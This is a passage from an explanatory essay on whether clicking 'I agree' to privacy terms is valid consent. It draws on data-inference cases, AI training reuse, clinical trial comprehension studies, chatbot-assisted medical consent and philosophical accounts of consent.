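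This seems right, and it changes what a good notice has to do. A one-line warning that the weather app sells location records could lead the woman to turn off location access, even if she would need to know far more to permit every later use of the records. The company could not use that warning as proof that she had agreed to whatever followed.

### Harms that appear when data are combined

A privacy lawyer might know exactly what "affiliates" and "legitimate business purposes" cover in the weather app's policy. She would still not know what a buyer could infer from her records, because that depends on what other information the buyer has. Solove calls this the problem of aggregation. As Susser summarizes it, pieces of information that do not seem sensitive can together reveal deeply personal facts, and people cannot predict this when they disclose each piece.

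A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly ordinary purchases can reveal a pregnancy. Suppose 2 percent of a store's customers are pregnant, and pregnant customers are three times as likely as others to buy each of five ordinary products. Suppose also that the purchases are otherwise unrelated. The odds that a customer is pregnant start at 1 to 49, and each of the five products in her basket triples them. If she buys all five, the odds rise to 243 to 49, a probability of about 83 percent.

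| Products bought | Odds | Probability of pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| 1 | 3 to 49 | 6% |
| 3 | 27 to 49 | 36% |
| 5 | 243 to 49 | 83% |

No single purchase reveals much about her, so if the store asked her permission to record each one, she could reasonably agree every time. Real purchases are not independent, so the actual figures would be lower, but a real store would also have data on far more than five products.

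The store could add a true and easily understood warning that it may infer sensitive facts from what she buys, but she still could not tell which facts it might infer. Almost every large store and app could truthfully give the same warning, so it would not help her choose between them.

### Inferences from other people's data

The store learned the multiplier of three in this example from other customers whose pregnancies it knew about, not from the customer it is scoring. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, use the retailer Target's pregnancy prediction score to make this point. Target searched purchase histories for signs of pregnancy and could then apply what it found to customers who had not told it they were pregnant. If a few people disclose a trait, a company can infer the same trait in everyone who shares their more easily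 observed habits. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority", because the few who consent make the choice for everyone else.

Even a woman who understood Target's methods perfectly and refused to reveal her pregnancy would still be exposed if she bought lotion there. Her refusal keeps that one fact out of her record, but Target can infer it from a pattern in other people's data. When she agrees to share her own data, she also helps companies make guesses about strangers, and she has no authority to consent for them.

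A skeptic might reply that people have always judged strangers by comparison with others, as when an insurer charges young drivers more, and that nobody needs the strangers' consent to do so. The skeptic may well be right about which inferences are wrong, but is also conceding that individual consent is not what makes inferences permissible.

Sometimes one person's consent directly exposes other people's data. A Facebook app called "thisisyourdigitallife" collected data on up to 87 million users, most of whom had never installed it. The firm Cambridge Analytica later used the data to build voter profiles for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. Most of the people affected never saw the app's terms, and even those who installed it had no reason to expect that use.

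### Terms that the company can change

Most online terms also include a clause that lets the company change them. Nissenbaum points out the irony that companies often give notice of this right in the policy itself, so a conscientious user has to keep rereading it. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* lists a lack of effective notice of changes among the worrying trends it found. In *Illusory Privacy*, Haley analyzed terms from hundreds of leading websites and concluded that reformers who concentrate on the length and complexity of the text miss the deeper problem, which is the platforms' unconstrained power.

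Suppose in January the weather app's policy forbids selling location records but also lets the company revise the policy at any time by posting a new version. In June the company posts a version that permits sales. The woman read and understood every word in January, but the clause that mattered most to her only described what the company intended at the time. If continued use counts as acceptance, she has agreed to the sale by continuing to check the forecast.

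Companies have a good reason to want this flexibility, since neither side can list every future use of the data when the user signs up, and a firm may later discover a valuable and harmless one. Economists call an agreement with such gaps an incomplete contract. Someone must have the right to fill the gaps, and a change clause gives that right to the company alone. The alternative is to ask users again for each new purpose, which costs money and produces more notices for people to ignore. A middle course would be to apply new terms only to data collected after the change, so that users who leave keep the original protections for the data they have already provided.

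### Reuse in AI training

AI training combines all these difficulties. A developer runs a very large number of examples through a model and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, or weights, to improve its predictions. Each person's data may shift the weights slightly, but the model's later output also depends on everyone else's data and on requests that users have not yet written. The developer can describe the model's purpose and test for particular problems, but cannot list what it will output.

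One possible consequence is that a model reproduces text from its training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2021) recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, including people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some of these came from a single document in the training data. The people concerned, or others, had put the information on a web page, and few of them could have guessed that a program would later reproduce it for a stranger.

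A company can also use a model trained on one group of people to make predictions about others, as Target did, and in that case one person's consent has almost no effect. If the woman keeps her messages out of the training data, the model will predict the behavior of people like her almost as well. If she agrees and later changes her mind, deleting her messages from the company's files does not change the trained model. To remove their influence, the company would have to retrain the model without them or use a method that approximates retraining.

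People can consent to something without knowing all its results. A novelist who publishes a book permits people to read it without knowing who they will be or what they will make of it, but the novelist knows roughly what readers do with novels. Someone who uploaded family photographs in 2010, under terms that let a company use them to "improve our services", did not have image generators in mind, and neither did the company's lawyers. Yet if a court reads those words broadly, they cover using the photographs to train an image generator.

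### What people believe after they have clicked

Clicking to agree also affects what people think they have a right to object to. Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler showed 1,441 American users of email and social media excerpts from privacy policies about Google's automated analysis of emails and Facebook's facial recognition. Some saw older wording that critics had found too vague to disclose the practice, while others saw newer, much more explicit wording. According to the University of Chicago Law School, the wording made no measurable difference, even though participants appeared to have read closely. Many thought the practices were highly intrusive but that users had authorized them.

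The participants seem to have started from what they already believed companies were allowed to do, whereas notices are usually assumed to inform people before they decide. That doesn't mean the participants thought of themselves as parties to a contract. *Consumer Perception of Legal Policies in Digital Technology* (2022), a survey by the Me2B Alliance, which tests how technology treats its users, found that only 45 percent of respondents identified terms of service as a contract. People can apparently feel that they have given permission without clearly understanding what they signed.

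*A Psychological Account of Consent to Fine Print* (2014), by the psychologist and legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, reports that most people consider agreement to standard terms less meaningful than agreement to negotiated terms, but would hold the consumer to both. When standard terms cause harm, people blame the consumer for not reading them, even though they see that the process is defective. Her later paper, *The Perverse Consequences of Disclosing Standard Terms* (2017), reports experimental evidence that unread fine print discourages people from challenging unfair deals.

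In *Commonsense Consent* (2020), Roseanna Sommers found that most laypeople think a person can consent even when someone has lied to get her agreement. She tested this with more than two dozen scenarios, including surgery, sex, police searches and contracts. In *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, Sommers and Meirav Furth-Matzkin used scenarios in which a seller makes a false promise, the written contract contradicts it, and the buyer signs without reading. Lay respondents tended to believe that the buyer had consented and that a court would enforce the contract as written. Respondents with legal training did not, since fraud is a standard ground for escaping a contract. The lay respondents' belief probably helps explain why fine print discourages deceived buyers from complaining.

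These are mostly judgments about imaginary cases, and someone who has actually lost money may fight harder than a survey respondent expects to. Still, the findings indicate that a notice nobody understands can lead the people it harms to blame themselves, which counts against the common defense that disclosure cannot hurt even if it does not help. Susser's warnings would probably avoid some of this damage if they came without an "I agree" button, because a user who has only been warned has less reason to think she has signed away her right to complain.

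## How much patients and research volunteers understand

When a woman accepts a weather app's terms, nobody explains them or checks what she thinks she agreed to. Patients and research volunteers have a much better chance of understanding what they consent to, because a trained person explains one decision at a time, must disclose the risks, and can answer questions. Even so, a quarter to a half of clinical trial volunteers seem to misunderstand basic facts about the trial they have joined.

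### How researchers test understanding

When someone considers joining a clinical trial, research staff give her a written form, explain it, answer her questions and ask her to sign. An ethics committee approves the form in advance but cannot oversee the conversation, as Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) point out in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*. The forms for large COVID-19 vaccine trials averaged over 8,000 words, about three times the length of the privacy policies that McDonald and Cranor measured. *The Definition of Placebo in the Informed Consent Forms of Clinical Trials* cites a finding that up to 69 percent of participants sign without reading. People skip the text in medicine too, but they may still have listened to the explanation.

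Researchers interview volunteers or give them a questionnaire to find out what they understood. In the most common questionnaire, Quality of Informed Consent (QuIC), volunteers read statements about the trial and mark whether they agree, disagree or are unsure. *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials* (Faisal, Wade and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 148 studies and found strong evidence of accuracy and consistency for only three instruments, which did not include QuIC.

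Most tests of understanding are closed-book, so they partly measure memory. Some researchers questioned people within an hour of the consent discussion, while others interviewed participants in an American cholesterol trial about five years after it ended. Someone who understood everything when she signed could easily fail a test years later. Guessing, on the other hand, raises scores. If 52 percent of people know the answer to a true-or-false question and the rest guess, about 76 percent will get it right.

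### What the pooled results show

The best overall figures come from *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015), which combined 103 studies covering 135 groups of participants. Its topics include randomization, in which chance decides which treatment each volunteer gets, and placebos, which are inactive treatments that researchers use for comparison.

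| What participants had to understand | Share who did |
|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% |
| Risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| Other treatment was available if they withdrew | 64.1% |
| Placebo | 53.3% |
| Randomization | 52.1% |

Only 54.9 percent could name at least one risk, probably because recognizing a risk on a list is easier than recalling one. Tam and colleagues found no improvement over 30 years.

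A volunteer in a placebo-controlled trial needs to grasp several of these facts together. On these figures, the share who understand withdrawal, risks, randomization and placebo cannot be higher than 52.1 percent, the lowest of the four. If understanding one of them had nothing to do with understanding another, the share would be

0.758 × 0.670 × 0.521 × 0.533 ≈ 0.14, or 14 percent.

The true share is probably somewhere in between, because people who grasp one of these facts are more likely to grasp the others.

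*PLOS ONE* has retracted a later paper that gave a far lower figure for placebo (*Retraction*, 2025), so nobody should rely on its results. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials*, had reported that only 4.8 percent of participants understood placebo and 39.4 percent understood randomization.

The 4.8 percent figure for placebo also conflicts with other numbers in the same paper. When Wu and colleagues grouped the studies by how developed the country was, they got 24.9, 43.4 and 64 percent for placebo. An average of these groups cannot be lower than 24.9 percent. The overall figure for confidentiality, 97.5 percent, is too high for the same reason, since the highest of the three groups reached only 88.8 percent.

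The likeliest cause is the way the researchers weighted the studies, though this is an inference from the published numbers. A common method gives each study a weight of

n / (p × (1 − p)),

where n is the number of participants and p the share who understood. The weight becomes enormous as p approaches 0 or 1. Suppose two studies have 100 participants each, and 50 percent understand placebo in one and 1 percent in the other. Their weights are 400 and about 10,100, so the pooled figure is 2.9 percent, although 25.5 percent of the 200 people understood.

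A random-effects model reduces this distortion by allowing for real differences between studies. Wu and colleagues reported using one, but they gave a margin of error for placebo of only 4.4 to 5.2 percent. Studies that differ this much should produce a far wider range.

Tam and colleagues' figures are more believable but still rough. Their placebo figure comes from only 15 groups of participants, compared with 79 for the right to withdraw. Results also vary widely between studies. In those collected in *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021), understanding of placebo ranged from 13 percent in an eye-disease trial to 87 percent in an arthritis trial. Forgetting may explain part of that gap, because the eye patients answered between two months and five years after giving consent, and the arthritis patients within four weeks.

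Understanding also varies with where people live. In a malaria vaccine trial in Mali, 85 percent of urban participants understood that taking part was voluntary, but only 21 percent of rural participants did. A single worldwide percentage doesn't show differences like this. The ranking of topics by how well people understand them is probably more reliable than the percentages. For example, more people understand that they may leave a trial than understand that chance decides their treatment.

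### The therapeutic misconception

A volunteer can know many facts about a trial and still misunderstand its purpose. In the early 1980s the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and his colleagues named this mistake the therapeutic misconception. It is the belief that research works like ordinary medical care.

In ordinary care, a doctor picks the drug and dose that suit the patient. In a trial, researchers may assign the drug at random, the staff may not know which drug a volunteer is getting, and the study's rules limit changes to the dose. Some tests may serve only to collect data. A volunteer who believes the staff chose her treatment for her benefit has therefore missed one of the main disadvantages of taking part.

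In 2004, Appelbaum, Charles Lidz and Thomas Grisso published interviews with 225 participants in 44 trials. They found that 31.1 percent wrongly believed the treatment would be tailored to their own needs, and 51.1 percent had unreasonable expectations of benefit. At least one of these mistakes was made by 61.8 percent. In Tam and colleagues' pooled result, by contrast, 62.4 percent of participants did not have the misconception. Much of the difference may come from definitions, because Tam and colleagues counted people as having the misconception only if they did not realize the treatment might fail.

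The 31.1 percent is probably the more reliable of Appelbaum's figures as a measure of misunderstanding. Believing that a doctor chose a treatment that was assigned at random is a factual error, whereas a cancer patient who tells an interviewer that she expects to get better may know the odds and be expressing hope.

Later studies have found the same pattern. One QuIC statement, which is usually false, is that all the treatments and procedures in the trial are standard for the volunteer's condition. *Assessment of the understanding of informed consent including participants’ experiences* reports the answers of 15 participants in research on diabetes in pregnancy. All 15 had known they were joining a clinical trial, yet 13 agreed with the statement and two were unsure. In a study of 50 American cancer patients that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska describe, everyone knew they were taking part in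 research, but only 20 percent understood that the benefit was uncertain and that taking part carried extra risks.

Even people who understand how a trial works may not understand its risks or that the treatment is unproven. *Knowledge and understanding of information after taking decision to participate or not* covers 80 men invited to join a trial that compared surgery with radiotherapy for prostate cancer. More than 80 percent knew about randomization and knew that the trial compared two treatments, but fewer than half answered correctly about the risks or about the treatment being unproven.

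A longer list of side effects would not correct the therapeutic misconception, because the volunteer is mistaken about whose interests the procedure serves. The mistake is easy to miss because she can repeat every risk on the form and still assume that the staff would never assign her a treatment that was worse for her. Whether her consent is still valid is a separate question.

### What raises understanding

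Researchers have tried many ways to improve on the usual conversation and form. The table covers 52 controlled trials from 2008 to 2018, which tested 60 methods on patients facing surgery or another medical procedure. A method counts as successful if patients who received it scored significantly higher on a comprehension test than patients who went through the usual process.

| Method | Successful | Tested |
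|---|---|---|
| Written material | 6 | 14 |
| Video, pictures or models | 15 | 27 |
| Several methods combined | 2 | 3 |
| Interactive digital programs | 11 | 13 |
| Discussion with a test or teach-back | 3 | 3 |

In teach-back, the clinician explains the procedure and asks the patient to describe it in her own words. If she gets something wrong, the clinician corrects it and asks again. A patient who thinks her operation is risk-free may nod along to an ordinary explanation, but she will probably reveal the mistake when she describes the operation herself.

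Three successes in three trials are weak evidence, because a method that works only half the time would succeed in all three one time in eight. In trials of consent to research, *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (2013) found that quizzes with feedback raised understanding in only one of three trials, which brings the total to four successes in six. Longer discussions raised understanding in three of six trials.

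The broader contrast is harder to attribute to chance. Interactive programs and discussions with a test or teach-back succeeded 14 times out of 16, compared with 21 out of 41 for written and audiovisual material. But 23 of the 52 trials had a high risk of bias, and a statistically significant gain can be small. Also, 44 of the trials tested whether patients understood the risks, but only 16 tested whether they knew their alternatives.

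Better writing can still help. Emanuel and colleagues randomly assigned 334 American adults to read one of three consent forms for the same stroke-prevention trial and asked them to imagine being patients. One form came from a real study, and the other two were revisions of it with simpler words and shorter sentences. Timers on each page discouraged skipping, and participants could not look back at the form while they answered 14 questions.

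| Form | Words | Correct answers | Felt well or very well informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 21 pages | 7,080 | 65.7% | 93.2% |
| Medium, 14 pages | 3,941 | 79.3% | 96.2% |
| Short, 3 pages | 1,376 | 69.3% | 95.9% |

The medium-length form raised the average score by about two questions out of 14. The short form was just as easy to read, but its readers scored no better than readers of the original, probably because it left out facts that the questions covered. This is Nissenbaum's transparency paradox on a small scale, though here the medium-length form worked fairly well.

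The language of the form can matter even more. In *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent*, 91 people with limited English imagined consenting to treatment for myeloma, a blood cancer. With an English form, 34.8 percent understood that the treatment would not cure the disease. With a bilingual form, 60 percent did, but two in five still did not.

In Emanuel and colleagues' experiment, almost everyone felt well informed, whichever form they had read. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska describe a similar gap between confidence and understanding among 105 patients in arthritis trials in Argentina, where 51.4 percent rated their knowledge of the study as high but only 14.3 percent scored high on the test. A clinician who asks "Do you understand?" will therefore learn very little from the answer.

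### Consent forms and chatbots based on language models

Language models can rewrite a consent form in seconds and answer questions for as long as a patient likes. Researchers have tested both uses, but much of the evidence is about how readable the text is or how patients feel.

The review *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* reports that OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 lowered the median reading level of consent forms at 15 academic medical centers from grade 13.9 to grade 8.9. In a Korean study of liver surgery, a language model made the text easier to read, but reviewers rated its descriptions of the risks lower. None of the studies of documents in the review showed that patients understood the simpler forms better.

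GPT-4 has also summarized consent forms for cancer trials. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* reports that more than 80 percent of people who read the summaries said their understanding had improved. These readers were judging their own understanding, and Emanuel and colleagues' results suggest that people would say much the same after reading a worse form. The model made errors when it went beyond the original text. Waters (2025), in *AI meets informed consent*, discusses using GPT-4 to write multiple-choice questions that test patients on what they have read. This may be more useful than the summaries, since writing a good test takes staff time and few clinics have one ready for each form.

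Randomized trials in which patients talk to an AI model are still rare. In *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI*, Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues (2026) found 33 studies of AI in medical consent. Only three were randomized trials, all with some risk of bias. They report that patients with AI assistance understood the risks of a procedure significantly better than patients whose physician led the consent process.

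Their other results measure different things. In counseling before vasectomies, clinicians rated the understanding of patients who had used AI higher (8.8 against 6.7), but these ratings were impressions, not test results. Other patients were less anxious or more satisfied. The ASCO Post's *LLM-Based Preoperative Patient Communications Alleviate Anxiety, Physician Workload*, which covers a 2026 trial with prostate cancer patients in Shanghai, also emphasizes lower anxiety and less work for doctors. A patient may be calmer because she understood her risks better or because she missed them.

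Ke (2026), in *Conversational AI Establishes Patient Understanding Before Clinician Contact*, reports a trial at a hospital in Singapore. The 130 participants, all adults awaiting surgery, either had the usual consultation about anesthesia or first talked to a chatbot that drew its answers from the hospital's consent materials. Afterwards, all of them rated on five-point scales their understanding of the risks, their confidence in the plan and their ability to explain the main risks. The groups differed by at most 0.12 points, well within the half-point margin Ke had set for equivalence. Patients in the chatbot group gave themselves similar scores even before they saw a clinician.

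The ratings cannot support Ke's conclusion that the chatbot had already established the patients' understanding. If Emanuel and colleagues had relied on how well informed people felt, they too would have found their three forms equivalent and missed a difference of almost 14 percentage points in test scores. The final comparison is also weak evidence about whether the chatbot could replace clinicians, because the chatbot group had the usual consultation as well.

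The trial's evidence is stronger for time savings, with the chatbot shortening consultation and paperwork by 19.3 minutes per patient. Clinicians found inaccuracies in the documentation for 16.9 percent of encounters, but none were severe. A hospital could use some of the saved time for teach-back.

Most of the studies that Dababneh and colleagues reviewed used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are much weaker than current models, so the errors they found may no longer be typical. But a better model does not fix a trial that never tests what its patients understand. A computer guide may well help people understand a consent form. The 2013 review describes an experiment from before language models in which patients with adequate health literacy understood a form better when a person or an interactive program took them through it than when they read it alone. The person and the program did about equally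 well.

### What carries over to clickwrap

Checking readers' comprehension can probably improve their understanding of online terms too. In the children's app experiment by Ma and colleagues, parents took a six-question quiz on the privacy policy and needed five correct answers to pass. With the best version, which added a slide-by-slide recap, 41.7 percent passed on the first attempt, not significantly more than with plain text. In three of the six versions, parents who failed saw which questions they had got wrong, reviewed the material and tried again. Of these parents, 66.4 percent improved their scores.

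This resembles teach-back, in which a clinician asks a patient to explain an operation in the patient's own words, but it is a much narrower test. The parents knew which questions were coming the second time, so they could look for those answers and ignore everything else. Teach-back can reveal misunderstandings that nobody thought to write a quiz question about.

Teach-back also takes time. If a weather app with a million users had a trained employee talk with each of them for ten minutes, it would need about 167,000 hours of staff time, or more than 80 people working for a year. A chatbot would eliminate most of that staff time, but each user would still spend ten minutes, about as long as it takes to read a typical policy, and few people are willing to do that for an app.

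Whoever checks someone's understanding also has to know the right answers. An anesthetist can correct a patient about the risks because hospitals have recorded what happened to many earlier patients, and a chatbot can draw on the same records. The company that makes the weather app can correct a user who thinks it never sells her location, but it has no comparable record of what buyers inferred from location data or how those inferences affected people. It can therefore test her on what the policy permits but not on what is likely to happen to her.

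A doctor who finds that a patient has misunderstood also has a professional duty to correct the misunderstanding, even if the patient then refuses treatment, but an app company that corrects one may lose a customer. If the company writes its own quiz to test users' understanding, it can ask whether the app uses cookies and leave out the sale of location records. Someone independent would have to choose the questions, and would need to know enough about the company's practices to tell which ones matter.

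## Whether valid consent requires understanding

Many trial volunteers misunderstand what they have joined. If misunderstanding makes consent invalid, much medical research wrongs its participants. Few experts seem willing to accept this conclusion. *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* (Millum and Bromwich, 2021) describes a study in which Laura Beskow and Kevin Weinfurt asked an expert panel which facts people must understand before they take part in biobank research, which uses stored tissue and data. A third of potential participants did not understand all the facts the panel had agreed on, even after reviewing them and being retested. Yet for several of these facts, more than 30 percent of the panel would not exclude people who did not understand them.

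Philosophers disagree about whether the experts were too lenient or their list was too long, and this disagreement is also relevant to people who accept online terms.

### Disclosure, description and context

Tom Dougherty's *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020) separates three things that valid consent might require:

- Disclosure: the person asking for consent has revealed certain information.
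- Description understanding: the person giving consent grasps a basic description of the act she is permitting.
- Context understanding: she grasps the act's purpose, risks and benefits, and the alternatives to it.

The woman with the weather app has description understanding if she knows that the company will record her location and sell the records. To have context understanding, she would also need some idea of what buyers might do with the records and whether other apps sell less data.

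Someone can break a duty to disclose without making consent invalid. In one of Dougherty's cases, a political candidate hides a donation that campaign finance rules require him to report. A neighbor invites him to dinner, which she would not have done had she known about the donor. The candidate has done wrong, but he is not trespassing in her house, because his duty exists to tell the public who funds politicians, not to help neighbors choose their guests. Privacy policies inform regulators as well as users, so a company that leaves something out may have failed the public without affecting anyone's consent.

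### Consent as autonomous authorization

Faden and Beauchamp hold the most demanding of the main views. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), they define informed consent as autonomous authorization, in which a person acts intentionally, understands what she is doing and is free of other people's control. Her understanding must be substantial but need not be complete. As Millum and Bromwich explain in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (2018), she must still understand every fact that would incline her to agree or refuse.

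The best argument that valid consent requires understanding starts from what it means to authorize something. A patient who authorizes an operation not only allows it but also adopts it as her own decision and takes on some of the responsibility for it. If a patient joins a drug trial believing that a doctor chose her drug, when it was actually assigned at random, it would be odd to hold her responsible for a plan she never had in mind.

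Faden and Beauchamp treat disclosure only as a means to understanding, so a patient who is already an expert can do without it. They also distinguish autonomous authorization from consent that merely satisfies the rules of a court or hospital. A signed form may satisfy every rule even though the patient authorized nothing, and tapping "I agree" is usually consent only in this second sense.

A user who skips the terms has hardly waived her right to information if she has no idea what information she is giving up. Many bioethicists think patients may waive this right, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the argument that people should be able to autonomously waive a right that serves their autonomy. But a patient who asks her surgeon to spare her the details knows roughly what she is declining to hear, whereas the woman with the weather app does not know that there is anything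 about location sales to decline.

Critics object that even people who think valid consent requires understanding do not act on that view, since they rarely call for a trial to stop when volunteers misunderstand it. This is fairly weak evidence against the view, because researchers have strong reasons to want trials to continue and a widespread practice can be wrong. Bioethics Today's *The Idea of a “Standard View” of Informed Consent* still treats autonomous authorization as the basic meaning of informed consent.

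### Consent as communication

In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill reject the emphasis on autonomy and argue that informed consent is mainly a way to permit particular acts that would otherwise violate someone's body, liberty or privacy. *Consent as a compositional act*, a paper on consent to the use of research data, summarizes their view that consent is a waiver of normative expectations and depends on effective communication.

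When one person gives another permission, both must have the same thing in mind. If a doctor explains one procedure and the patient thinks it is a different one, they have not agreed on anything. The doctor therefore has to convey the relevant information and the patient has to understand it, and neither is enough alone. This view explains what is wrong with an 8,000-word consent form better than the autonomy view does. The form may disclose everything and still communicate very little, and that is the fault of whoever wrote it.

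The harder question is how much people must understand to give valid consent. Dougherty reads Manson and O'Neill as requiring them to understand the risks, benefits and alternatives. But if consent serves to permit an act, it may be enough for both sides to have the same act in mind.

### Telling people a lot and requiring them to understand a little

The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan argued in 2003 that bioethicists had confused an aim with a requirement. Researchers disclose information in the hope that volunteers will understand it, but that does not make understanding a condition of valid consent. He had in mind trials whose expected benefit to the volunteer outweighs the risk. If an ethics committee has confirmed this, the volunteer's medical interests are safe even if she has misjudged the risks.

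In *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, Bromwich (2014) replies that hardly any trials fit this description. Even a trial that compares two standard treatments usually involves extra blood draws, scans or biopsies, which add risk without helping the volunteer. The few studies that add no such procedures do aim at the patient's good, so a volunteer who believes this is correct. Bromwich still thinks Sreenivasan was right to separate the duty to disclose from any requirement that people understand.

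Millum and Bromwich (2018) develop this into a full account, in which a person giving consent must understand only three things: that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. The third requires that she and the person asking have the same understanding of what she is permitting. For example, a patient who thinks a doctor wants to "draw" his blood with a pencil has not permitted the doctor to use a needle.

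Millum and Bromwich describe the case of Vincent, who is squeamish about needles. He agrees to a muscle biopsy when Dr. Al-Bishi asks whether she may insert a needle into his arm. The consent form describes the needle accurately and she has offered to show it to him, but he doesn't look. He imagines the thin needle of an ordinary blood draw, but the biopsy requires a much larger gun needle, which he would have refused. Millum and Bromwich say that whether his consent is valid depends on what he and Dr. Al-Bishi each took "needle" to mean.

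| What Vincent understood | What the doctor meant | What he permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Any medical needle | The gun needle | The gun needle |
| A blood-draw needle | Any medical needle | Only a blood-draw needle |
| A blood-draw needle | The gun needle | Nothing |

Clickwrap agreements can fail to meet even the supposedly minimal requirement that both parties share an understanding of what the user is permitting. Suppose a weather app asks a user to share location data with "partners". If she thinks this means the firms that supply the forecast, but the company means advertisers, she has not permitted sharing with advertisers. If she never read the word, it is hard to see how she and the company shared any understanding of it.

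Millum and Bromwich argue that valid consent requires much more disclosure than understanding. They compare two trials of a drug that has risks A, B, C and D. In one, the researcher knows only about A and B, and tells the volunteer about both and that there may be unknown risks. In the other, the researcher tells the volunteer the same things but also knows about C and keeps it to herself. Both volunteers understand the same facts, so understanding cannot explain why only the first seems to have given valid consent. Millum and Bromwich's explanation is that the second researcher controlled the volunteer's decision by choosing what he got to consider.

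On this account, a researcher must disclose whatever she knows, has reason to think relevant to the decision, and judges that the volunteer would reasonably expect to hear. She must also put it in a form he can follow. Bromwich and Millum (2013), in *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation*, apply this to two cases. In 1963, researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected 22 patients with live cancer cells and told them only that it was a skin test for immunity. The patients' consent was invalid because the researchers didn't tell them about the cancer cells. In an invented case, Dawn receives a clear consent form for an asthma study, gets bored after two minutes and signs it anyway. Her consent may well be valid, because nobody kept anything from her.

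Dawn knew that she was joining an asthma study at a reputable hospital, so she had a fair idea of what she was permitting. She also had a readable form and an appointment at which to ask questions. People accepting online terms rarely have either. Millum and Bromwich (2021) point out that medical consent forms look so much like terms and conditions that their format suggests nobody is expected to read them. They add that people who keep using forms they know will not inform anyone, even though better ones are available, risk exercising the same illegitimate control as people who withhold facts. A company that knows almost none of its users open its policy seems to run the same risk.

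The account has two weaknesses when applied to companies. First, users who have learned to expect little candor might no longer "reasonably expect" to hear about location sales, so companies' bad practice could lower the standard for disclosure. Second, under this account, a researcher who negligently fails to learn of a risk does not invalidate anyone's consent, because she cannot withhold what she does not know. Millum and Bromwich (2021) answer that she has breached a separate professional duty to keep up with her field. App companies have no comparable duty, so a company could keep its users' consent valid by never asking what buyers do with the data.

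On the minimal view of consent, a volunteer who barely listens may still understand enough to waive his rights. In one example, Billy stares out of the window while a doctor explains an early trial of a brain implant for epilepsy. His consent may be valid, but the doctor has a duty of care to find out whether he has grasped the risks before she enrolls him. In medicine, such professional duties help catch the worst mistakes. Applying the minimal view to clickwrap without those duties gives people much weaker protection than its defenders have in mind.

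### Consent as a fair transaction

Miller and Wertheimer (2011) argue in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* that the autonomy view is unfair to both volunteers and researchers. A volunteer may want to join a study that is good for her, and it seems disrespectful to turn her away because she failed a question about randomization. Researchers need to know when they may rely on someone's agreement, and there must be some limit to how hard they have to work to make people understand.

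Miller and Wertheimer compare two trials of depression treatments, which PRIM&R, an American research ethics association, describes in *Informed Consent, Fair Transaction, and Fond Remembrance*. One randomly assigns patients to either of two standard treatments with similar risks and benefits. Some patients wrongly believe that the doctor will choose the better one for them. Miller and Wertheimer accept these patients' consent, because the researchers disclosed the facts clearly and the mistake does the patients little harm.

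The other trial compares an experimental drug with a placebo. A patient who makes the same mistake here may go without treatment while believing her doctor has prescribed the best one available. Her consent is invalid because she has missed a serious disadvantage of taking part. So a person has to understand more when she stands to lose more by misunderstanding.

Miller and Wertheimer argued that the important question is whether the person asking for consent may go ahead. They imagine a woman who agrees to lend her lawn mower, having misheard a neighbor's request for her lawn blower. The neighbor does nothing wrong by taking the blower, whether or not the woman really consented to lend it. Millum and Bromwich (2018) reply that the validity of consent still matters when what was done can be undone. If the neighbor had asked to keep the blower, the woman would have reason to ask for it back.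 Similarly, a company that innocently misread a user's agreement could be blameless for collecting her data and still have to delete it.

PRIM&R's essay objects that people should always know they are research subjects, however small the risk. In *Two Models of Informed Consent*, Jansen (2022) considers a volunteer who has had every chance to learn about a trial but does not want to know, and the researcher knows this. If enrolling her would be wrong, fairness does not easily explain why, because she had a fair opportunity to learn. Jansen concludes that research needs a different model of consent from ordinary care, where the doctor's aims are closer to the patient's. An app company's aims differ from its users' at least as much as a researcher's differ from a volunteer's.

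The fair-transaction view is probably the most attractive for everyday terms, because it explains why nobody worries about an unread cloakroom ticket. But Miller and Wertheimer rely on an ethics committee to review the risks before anyone signs up. Nobody reviews the weather app this way, so the company that wants the woman's agreement also decides whether the stakes are low enough that she doesn't need to understand the terms.

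### Several conditions with separate grounds

Dougherty thinks that each of these views is too simple. He starts with a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in which officials dig up hazardous waste to move it, and a pedestrian is injured while taking a shortcut through the site. Whether she is responsible depends partly on what went through her mind, but also on whether the officials had a good reason to dig, took reasonable precautions and warned people. If they did none of this, they cannot excuse themselves by saying that she chose to walk there. But she cannot blame them for her ignorance if they put up a clear sign and she stopped reading after "Warning".

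The same reasoning applies to a patient whose physician does not tell him that removing his prostate will make him sterile. He signs the consent form, although he is unwilling to become sterile. The steps are:

1. The physician has a duty to help the patient decide well, which includes telling him about sterility.
2. The physician breaches that duty.
3. The patient agrees because of the breach.
4. The physician therefore cannot appeal to the agreement to justify the operation.

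The third step matters because, if the patient had wanted the operation regardless of sterility, the physician would have been negligent but the consent would not have resulted from the silence. Dougherty's duty also covers what the person asking can reasonably be expected to know. A company that avoids finding out what data buyers do would therefore fail his test, although it might pass Millum and Bromwich's.

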